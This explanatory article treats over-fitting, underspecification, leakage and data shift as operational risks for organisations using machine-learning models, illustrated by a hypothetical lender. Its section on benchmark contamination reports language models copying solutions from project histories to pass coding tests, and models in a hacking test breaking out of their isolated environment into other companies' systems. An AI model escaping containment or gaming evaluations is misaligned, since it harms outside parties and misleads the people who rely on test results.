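# Over-fitting, underspecification and data shift as operational risks for organisations that use machine learning

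## How organisations come to rely on a model's test score

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule for making predictions from past examples, without a programmer writing the rule by hand. The result is a model, a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and returns a prediction about it. Organisations use such models to grant credit, detect fraud, set prices and plan repairs. They usually adopt a model after a test on examples that the developers had set aside, and they base their plans on the test result. Over-fitting, underspecification and data shift can each cause the model to make unexpected predictions once it is in use. Those predictions can lead to bad loans, missed diagnoses or fines, so they fall under what risk managers call operational risk.

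Much of the vocabulary for this risk comes from banking. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use artificial intelligence in some form, according to the European Central Bank's supervisory arm. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, reported that use increased strongly between 2023 and 2024, including in credit scoring and fraud detection. The problem extends beyond banks. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022), in *Managing New Technology*, use credit scoring as their example of a typical bank model, but they also count as models an airline's forecast of seat prices, a restaurant's forecast of which dishes will sell and a telecoms operator's forecast of faults in bad weather.

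### From past loans to a new decision

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, scores each one with a model, and approves 60,000 loans of $10,000 each, for a total of $600 million. When a borrower defaults, the lender recovers part of the money and loses $6,000. Each percentage point added to the default rate therefore means 600 more defaults and $3.6 million more in losses.

The lender's developers begin with records of past loans. Each record shows what the lender knew on the day of the application (income, existing debts, earlier missed payments) and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The developers clean the records, choose a type of model, a training method and various settings, and decide how they will check the model. The whole procedure, from raw data to checked model, is called the pipeline.

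Training requires a measure of how bad a prediction is, which developers call the loss. The term does not refer to the lender's financial losses. In its simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Models that predict probabilities usually train on a finer version, which gives a confident mistake a higher loss than a hesitant one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce the loss on the training records. The average loss over a set of cases is the model's average error on that set.

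Many training methods start from random parameter values and work through the records in random order. A single number, the random seed, fixes these choices so that a developer can repeat a run. A different seed gives a somewhat different model from the same data, and the lender has no business reason to prefer one seed to another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) lists the seed, the order of the data and even the hardware among the arbitrary choices that can shape a model's properties.

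The finished model gives each new applicant a probability of default. Someone at the lender then uses the test results to choose a cut-off, and applicants whose probability is below it get the loan. The lender expects the 60,000 people it approves to default at about the same rate as past borrowers below that cut-off did in the test, and it sets its interest rate and reserves to cover defaults at that rate.

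### What a held-out test guarantees

Before training, the developers set aside a random part of the records. Afterwards they run the finished model on this part and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. Such a held-out test measures performance on cases that played no part in training but come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities that the word "error" easily blurs. One is the error that the developers measure:

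R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n the number of held-out cases, xᵢ the description of case i, yᵢ its true outcome and ℓ the loss. The other is the expected error, the quantity that the lender wants to know:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the average the model would reach over an unlimited supply of cases from the same source. In statistical terms, the source is the training distribution, the mix of cases and outcomes from which the lender's records are drawn.

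The measured error is a valid estimate of the expected error under three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call necessary and sufficient. First, the held-out data must be independent of the model. A developer who tries two hundred versions and keeps the one with the best test score breaks this condition. Second, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful if the records include several loans to the same household. Third, there must be enough cases. If a model gets 5% of 10,000 held-out cases wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. With 500 cases it is about 1.9 points, and a gap of that size in the default rate would be worth nearly $7 million a year to the lender.

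When the conditions hold, the lender has a sound forecast. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. This contract is narrower than most users of a test score suppose, because it does not cover single applicants, subgroups or changed conditions.

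A model can have a low average error rate and still be wrong often for a small group. For example, a model that makes 500 errors in 10,000 held-out cases has an error rate of 5%. Those errors could be split between 285 among 9,500 ordinary applicants (3%) and 215 among 500 applicants with very short credit histories (43%).

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for the likely effect of a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Without assumptions about how the data arise, no useful method can guarantee each individual patient a 95% chance of a correct range. When patients are described by continuous measurements, any method with that guarantee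 would have to give ranges of infinite expected width.

A seemingly more modest guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get it is to demand 99.5% accuracy overall. At most 0.5% of all ranges then fail, so even if every failure fell within one group of that size, only 5% of the group would be affected. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time are generally very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Their result concerns guarantees for all possible groups at once. The lender can still measure the error for any group it has thought of, provided the test contains enough of its members.

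Hospital alarms provide a real example of how two averages can differ. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) built a system that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, and they capped the share of silenced alarms that could be genuine. Under a 10% cap, the system silenced 10,138 alarms over repeated runs on recorded data, and 690 of them (6.8%) were genuine. But those 690 made up 16% of all 4,323 genuine alarms. Syed and Yasaei note that a clinician would ask about the 16%, and they recommend a 5% cap, under which the system silenced 105 genuine alarms.

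The remaining limit is that the test cases may differ from the cases the model meets in use. A held-out test is informative about performance in use only so far as the distribution of those cases, the deployment distribution, matches the training distribution. For a lender, the two differ from the first day. A lender learns whether people repay only if it has lent to them, so its records, and any test set drawn from them, describe past borrowers, while the model must score everyone who applies. Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that this distorts both the training and the evaluation of credit models. In the example, the lender refuses 40,000 applicants a year and never finds out how many of them would have repaid.

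### Three things people mean by an unexpected prediction

The phrase can refer to an average result that is worse than expected, as when the lender budgets for one default rate and gets a higher one. Each decision may look normal on its own, and the lender discovers the shortfall only after enough loans have either been repaid or gone into default.

An individual output can be arbitrary even when a model's average performance matches its test score. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 image classifiers for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and model type. Within each combination, the classifiers differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Even so, models in the same group disagreed on about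 1.2% of cases in the most consistent combination and 50% in the least consistent. A case counted as a disagreement if even one of the 50 models differed from the rest, but the diagnosis in such a case may still depend on the random starting values. Similarly, a lender's model might approve an applicant when trained with one random seed and refuse the same applicant when trained with another.

The phrase can also refer to a confident output on unfamiliar input. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give a small example of a model trained on a wave-shaped curve between −π and π, which fits the curve well in that range and goes wrong outside it. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, and this estimate grows outside the range, which warns the user. Most models in practical use cannot do this, according to Valdenegro-Toro.

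Some models not only fail to flag unfamiliar inputs but also report high confidence in their predictions for them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network almost always does this far from its training data. The output of such a network is made up of many flat pieces joined together, and the outermost piece continues beyond the training data. As inputs get further from that data, the scores for the competing answers usually drift further apart, which pushes the stated probability closer to 100%. The problem persisted years later, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) proposes a new way of training against it. An applicant with an income pattern that appears nowhere in the lender's records may thus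 get a default probability of 1%, and the loan officer sees the same 1% as for a well-understood case.

A model is over-fitted when it matches chance patterns in the data used to train or select it, so that its measured performance is higher than its performance on fresh data from the same source. A pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined. Data shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution.

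An unexpected result can have several possible causes, and these can act together. Over-fitting and data shift can each make a model's average performance worse than expected, and an organisation that sees only the average cannot tell which is responsible. An applicant unlike those in the training data is an example of data shift, but the model's prediction for that applicant may also depend on the random seed used in training, which is an effect of underspecification.

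### Operational risk and model risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023), part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, gives the standard definition of operational risk: the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, including fines, punitive damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

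Definitions of model risk differ in breadth. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. Under the guidance, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if someone misapplies it. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2024), which supervises banks, also includes breaches of law and harm to a firm's reputation among the possible consequences. The European Union's capital rules for banks define model risk more narrowly, as loss from decisions based principally on the output of internal models, where the cause is an error in the model's design, development, parameter estimation, implementation, use or monitoring.

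Model risk is part of operational risk under the same European rules, and Toye Scott and colleagues classify it the same way. This is reasonable for financial losses, since a pipeline is an internal process and a model is a system. It does not quite work for the British definition of model risk, which includes damage to reputation, because Basel's definition of operational risk excludes reputational risk.

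Suppose that the lender's model scores freelancers too favourably. Some of them would have defaulted under any model. This is credit risk, which the interest rate is meant to cover. The additional defaults caused by the faulty model fit the definitions of both model risk and operational risk, although a bank may still count them as credit risk when it calculates its capital. A fine for treating applicants unlawfully would also be an operational loss. If newspapers reported the affair, the damage to the lender's reputation would count as model risk under the British supervisor's definition, but not as operational risk under the Basel or European definitions.

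## Over-fitting and test scores that are too good

The lender's budget depends on the measured error R̂(f) being close to the expected error R(f). The difference between the two is the generalisation gap:

gap(f) = R(f) − R̂(f)

A positive gap means that the model's error rate on fresh cases from the same source is higher than the measured rate. If the developers finalise the model before anyone looks at the test cases, the gap averages zero over repeated tests, and a single test overstates the error about as often as it understates it. Over-fitting, whether to the training records or to a test set that developers use to choose among many models, tends to make the measured error too low. Leakage, in which the data contain information that the model will not have in use, has the same effect.

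### Noise in the training data

Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that don't appear on an application form, such as an illness or a lost job. Suppose three of the lender's past borrowers were 41 years old, rented their homes and held four credit cards, and all three defaulted for unrelated reasons. A model that is flexible enough will fit this coincidence and give the next such applicant a high probability of default. Fitting the coincidence lowers the model's error on the training records but raises its error on new cases. A test on held-out records reveals the problem, because the coincidence is unlikely to recur in them.

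In the traditional textbook account, as a model gains parameters, its error on fresh cases first falls, because the model captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it captures more of the noise. On this account, developers should stop adding parameters at the bottom of the U-shaped curve and treat a training error of zero as a warning sign.

Very large neural networks do not fit this account. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave images random labels and found that ordinary networks could still learn every label in the training set. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network also fitted the training set perfectly, but it labelled new images well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) described a fuller pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases falls, rises to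 a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

Linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, shows how this can happen. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) analysed the case in which the training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Let n be the number of training records, p the number of weights and σ² the variance of the noise. For independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, noise in the training records adds an average of σ²·p/(n − p − 1) to the squared error on fresh cases when p is below n − 1, and σ²·n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. In the second case the model also loses a share 1 − n/p of the true pattern. With 1,000 records, the formulas give these values:

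| Weights (p) | Error added by noise, in multiples of σ² | Share of the true pattern lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0% |
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

When a model has about as many weights as there are records, very few choices of weights fit every record, noise included. Those that do tend to have large weights that nearly cancel one another, which makes predictions for new cases erratic. With 10,000 weights, far more than the number of records, infinitely many choices fit. The choice with the smallest weights spreads the noise across so many of them that it barely affects any new prediction.

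The last column shows that size alone is not enough. When all inputs matter equally, the largest model in the table loses most of the real pattern along with the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, worked out when a perfect fit is harmless. Roughly, a few strong directions in the data must carry the real pattern, and a very large number of weak ones must absorb the noise. It is still uncertain how far this explains large neural networks, because the proofs concern much simpler models.

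The textbook account of over-fitting still holds for models with fewer parameters than training records, which include many credit scorecards. For larger models, neither a high parameter count nor a low training error, even one of zero, shows whether the model will predict well on new data, so developers depend almost entirely on the held-out test.

### Choosing among many models on one test set

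Suppose that the lender's developers train 100 candidate models, each of which would classify 90% of fresh cases correctly. They score every candidate on the same 2,000 held-out cases. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, which is about 1.7 points. The developers then report an accuracy of 91.7% for a model that is no better than the other 99. If the missing accuracy took the form of additional defaults among the 60,000 approved loans, there would be about 1,000 of them, at a cost of some $6 million a year.

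The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.0 point for ten to 2.2 points for a thousand. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so with 10,000 cases the best of 100 candidates would look only 0.75 points too good.

Assuming that the candidates' scores are independent is pessimistic, because models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake that all candidates share gives none of them an advantage. If the scores of any two candidates had a correlation of 0.8, the excess in the lender's example would fall from 1.7 points to about 0.75. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity between models as one explanation of why public test sets have remained useful for so long.

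The example is also optimistic in assuming that the developers trained all 100 candidates before they saw any test result. In practice, developers often look at the scores and then design the next model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) treats this adaptive case as the real reason for concern.

An extreme example shows why. If 1,000 "models" guess repayment or default by tossing a coin, and each is scored on the same 2,000 cases, the best will get about 53.6% right. If the 500 or so that scored above 50% then vote on each case, the majority vote will be right on about 65% of those 2,000 cases, but on 50% of new ones. Because the test results were used to choose which models vote, the final model combines hundreds of small chance advantages on the test cases into a large one.

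Developers usually protect against this by dividing the data into three parts. They train on the first, compare candidate models on the second, called the validation set, and use the third, the test set, once at the end. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until then. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), suggests reserving several test sets for repeated rounds of development and turning each into a validation set once developers have used it.

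Cross-validation, in which developers rotate the roles of training and validation data, can still produce scores that are too good if they use the same data to choose and score the final model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When a result on the training data roughly agrees with the held-out result, the analyst receives only the training result. Otherwise the algorithm returns the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the individual held-out cases and can reuse them many more times.

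### How well-known test sets held up

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that some of the reported progress was over-fitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

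Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the rise in measured error into three parts:

R̂′ − R̂ = (R − R̂) + (R′ − R) + (R̂′ − R′)

The primes mark the new test set. The first part is the generalisation gap on the old test set, which grows if researchers have over-fitted it. The second is the difference between the two sources of images, and the third is chance in the new sample, which could account for only about one point on ImageNet.

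The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, although over-fitting should have hurt them most because they came after the most tuning. Each additional point of accuracy on the original test set came with 1.1 additional points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the models ranked in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked online workers whether each image showed a given object. When they built another ImageNet test set from the images that workers had picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They could not rule out that over-fitting had lowered all models' accuracy by a similar amount.

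*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by how often workers picked them, but they had only a few workers' answers for each image, so an image could enter the new set because its selection rate was high by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the images again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

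Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner test of over-fitting. It divides each contest's test cases into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most contests the scores agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the difference was at most about one percentage point.

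The exceptions had identifiable faults. One contest had a public test set of 90 cases, another drew all its data from seven people, and a third did not split its cases at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggested 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, whereas the lender has 2,000.

Newer experiments mostly support these findings, which are now several years old. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing a model's settings on the test set, which textbooks forbid, with choosing them on a validation set. The experiment involved training 36,000 models on five datasets and picking the best of 30 random combinations of settings at a time. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.8 points on a text dataset of fewer than 3,000 examples.

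When Fregonara and colleagues used the test set to choose every model's settings, the ranking of the models hardly changed. When they did this for only one model at a time, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. They tried settings at random, though, and a search that learns from earlier results could over-fit more.

Tuning can also lead developers to choose the wrong model even when they keep the final test set separate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines cases in which further tuning improves the validation score but makes the chosen model worse on fresh data. About 40% of the tuning runs it analysed showed this effect.

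### Trading strategies that worked only in the past

Finance provides a much less comforting example. Before investing in a trading strategy, analysts usually run a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past prices. They can try many versions in an afternoon. A common measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. With five years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 0.45. The best of 45 independent worthless strategies will therefore show a ratio of about 1 and look like a respectable investment.

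*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that analysts can produce a high simulated performance after relatively few trials. It adds that they rarely report how many trials they ran, so investors cannot work out how far to discount the result.

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies from Quantopian, an online platform where amateurs and professionals wrote trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its creation. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Later performance fell further short of the backtest for strategies whose creators had run more backtests, which is what over-fitting would produce.

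Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm's research site, summarised a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The strategies' performance fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live use. Over-fitting may not explain the whole drop, because markets change and a profitable pattern can disappear once other traders exploit it.

Over-fitting is probably a bigger problem for trading strategies than for Kaggle entries because the strategies contain so little real signal. In a large contest, the better models lead by more than the chance error in their scores, so the ranking mostly reflects merit. Most trading strategies have a true advantage near zero and can be tested on only one price history, so luck mostly determines which ones score best. An organisation that forecasts rare or noisy events from a few years of records is closer to the trader's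 position than to the Kaggle contestant's.

### Leakage

A leaking dataset can mislead even developers who use their test set only once. Suppose that the lender's records include the number of calls from its collections department. The model will learn that borrowers with many calls default. It will score very well on the held-out cases, but no new applicant will have received such a call. A larger test set would not help, because every additional case would contain the same information.

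Other forms are harder to notice. Developers may fill in missing incomes with an average calculated from all records, including the test cases, or put one loan to a household in the training set and another loan to the same household in the test set. They may also train on loans from 2025 and test on loans from 2023, so that the model's predictions benefit from data from a recession that nobody knew about in 2023.

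Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews of published research and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. For example, the reviews found pitfalls in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology and 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry. The reviews used different methods and some also counted other errors, so these figures do not give a general rate of leakage.

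Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every such claim failed because of leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone, and a buyer who sees only a vendor's summary of its tests has even less information. The vendor can check for leakage before release.

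### Contaminated benchmarks for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Many benchmarks are also public, which can lead to contamination, the form of leakage in which the training data contains test questions or their answers, or the model gains access to the answers during the test.

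Test questions can end up in training data without any intent to cheat. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, from which they are difficult to remove. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions as sources, and notes that some developers include test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

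The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented example. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmers' fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some of them. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

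OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of its earlier models had often failed. At least 59% had faulty tests or descriptions, so correct solutions could fail. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that has learned the original solution can meet a requirement that no one could infer from the description.

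OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some broken tasks. It could have done so by guessing unstated requirements, by already knowing the solution, or because the tests checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

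Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words. These filters miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the general training text and all the material from later training stages. They found an equivalent of every question in one set of programming problems, and of 76% of the questions in a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

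To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues took a benchmark of reasoning puzzles that had no equivalents in the later-stage data or the sample they had searched. They rewrote half of the puzzles and mixed the new versions into the training data for three models, at about the rate they had estimated for real data. On the other half, whose rewritten versions were not in the added data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten puzzles. Because scores rose on puzzles that had been left out, keeping some benchmark questions secret would not have revealed the inflation.

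It is less clear whether the models had learned to reason better in general. Their scores on a related benchmark mostly stayed flat, but they were close to chance, so the benchmark was a weak check. In a separate experiment with programming problems, reworded questions also raised the score on a second benchmark, from 55% to 67%. So some of the gain from contamination can be real skill, and Spiesberger and colleagues caution against treating benchmark progress as an illusion.

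*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) explains why a private test set offers only partial protection. It keeps the questions out of the training data, but the model may still have learned from the documents they are based on, such as the published case reports behind a medical test. A question may ask for a forecast of something that had already happened when the training data were collected. The questions may also follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer them without the reasoning they are meant to test.

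A model with access to files or the internet may find the answers to a test while taking it. Stronger isolation helps, but it can fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their closed environment and into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them the answers.

Published scores rarely come with enough information to judge any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers assess 41 documents that report or discuss such scores. None of the documents addressed all five routes, and only roughly 13% stated how much computing time or how many attempts the model had received. That percentage is approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a document. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the reassuring Kaggle study, now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable, according to Quanta Magazine's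 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### What a buyer may infer from a vendor's score

For a conventional prediction model, a buyer can estimate how much the test score is likely to be inflated from the size of the test set and the number of candidates the vendor scored on it. Suppose a vendor tried 1,000 independent candidates, all with a true accuracy of 90%, without using earlier results to design later candidates. The best score would overstate the true accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on 50,000 test cases, and by more than 4 points on 500. If the vendor cannot say how many candidates it tried, the buyer lacks the information needed to interpret the score.

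Rankings are more reliable than absolute scores, but only if all vendors followed the same procedure. The experiments by Fregonara and colleagues show how easily one model can overtake another when only one of them has benefited from access to the test set. Vendors of language models do not all train on the same contaminated text, so a public ranking may partly reflect how much of the test material each model saw in training.

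*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every ranking of coding tools should come with an audit trail. This would include the results of checks for faulty tasks and leakage, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the task does not state, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Buyers can ask vendors for this information. They can also ask for the score on a related benchmark, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend, since a gain on one benchmark alone suggests that the model has learned that benchmark's style of question.

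The most useful evidence is a test on the buyer's own recent cases, which the vendor has never had. If the lender scores one finished model on 2,000 such cases, the number of candidates the vendor tried no longer matters, and an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. If the lender tests five equally good models from different vendors and buys the one with the highest score, that choice introduces a small selection bias, and the winning score will be up to 0.8 points too high on average. The lender can remove this bias by scoring the winner again on a second batch of cases that was not used in the comparison.

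## Underspecification and models that differ despite equal test scores

Suppose the lender has dealt with over-fitting and leakage, and its measured accuracy of 90% is sound. Its developers run the same pipeline ten times with different random seeds, and all ten models classify 90% of fresh cases correctly, so the lender has no reason from the test to prefer any of them. The models may still disagree about which applicants will default, and their accuracy may differ widely once the lender enters a new market.

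### The set of equally good models

Let F stand for all the models that the pipeline could return, and f* for the one with the lowest measured error. For a small tolerance ε, the set of equally good models is

S(ε) = { f ∈ F : R̂(f) ≤ R̂(f*) + ε }

If the best model has an error of 10% and the lender sets ε at one percentage point, every model with a measured error of up to 11% belongs to the set. A much smaller tolerance would make little sense with 2,000 test cases, because if two models disagree on 8% of those cases, chance alone can make their scores differ by about 1.2 points. Researchers call S(ε) the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Definitions vary, and Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, use training error and a fixed limit, on the grounds that developers make their arbitrary choice during training.

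A large set of models can do harm if its members make different predictions on cases that are rare in the records but common in use. Suppose the lender's records show whether each applicant has a salaried job and whether a salary is paid into an account at the lender. The two entries agree for 99% of past borrowers. Model A relies on the job entry and model B on the account entry, and the models are otherwise identical. On 2,000 held-out cases they can disagree on only about 20, so their error rates differ by at most one percentage point.

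The lender then starts taking applications through a comparison website, where 30% of applicants have a salaried job but bank elsewhere. Models A and B can now disagree on that 30%, and the held-out test contained almost no information about which model would be right.

Training and validation both measure only a model's error on records from the same source, so whatever else influences the run, such as the seed or the order of the records, determines the choice between A and B. According to D'Amour and colleagues, the set may well contain a model with the required behaviour, but the pipeline does not reliably return it.

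Large neural networks are especially prone to underspecification because so many settings of their parameters fit the training records equally well. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that each trained version is vulnerable to different changes in the inputs. A small, carefully chosen change roughly tripled the error of one version but barely changed that of an equally good version.

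### When every retrained model fails alike

A model can also fail in use because the behaviour that causes the failure improves its test score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, so the marks predicted cancer in both the training and the held-out photographs. Because a model that ignores the ink scores worse on such a test, retrained models will tend to use it whatever their seed. The ink will be missing when the model is used on patients whom no doctor has yet examined.

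In this example, the desired behaviour conflicts with a high test score, and an organisation facing such a conflict has to change its data or accept a lower score. In an underspecified pipeline, a model with the desired behaviour scores as well as the others, and chance determines whether the pipeline produces it. The organisation may therefore be able to require that behaviour without lowering the test score.

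Retraining a model with several seeds helps show whether its pipeline is underspecified. If some versions lose far more accuracy than others in new conditions, it is. If all versions lose the same amount, the seed is not the problem, but the pipeline may still be underspecified, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models.

### Two epidemics that begin alike

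A standard model of epidemics shows underspecification with only two parameters. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who are infected (I) and those who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β · (I/N) · S

dI/dt = β · (I/N) · S − I/D

Here β is the number of people whom an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

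dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference and nothing more about β or D. The following two diseases would produce the same early counts, with infections doubling about every three and a half days:

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 10 | 2 |
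| Early growth rate β − 1/D, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected by each early case (β · D) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

The last row follows from the formula 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which holds if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start. In a city of a million people, hospitals would have to prepare for 300,000 simultaneous infections in one case and 45,000 in the other.

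D'Amour and colleagues simulated data from exactly these equations, so the form of the model was correct. Two pairs of parameters fitted the early data identically but led to peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, which is an arbitrary technical setting.

Counting early cases more precisely would hardly help, because the two curves separate only after the number of susceptible people has fallen noticeably. Epidemiologists who advise governments constrain their models with outside knowledge. For example, if doctors know from their patients that the infectious period is about ten days, the growth rate then determines β.

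### Experiments with retrained models

To find out whether full-sized systems have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues retrained each of several pipelines many times with small arbitrary changes. They confirmed that the resulting models scored alike on held-out data and then measured them under other conditions. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the seed:

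| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out test | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
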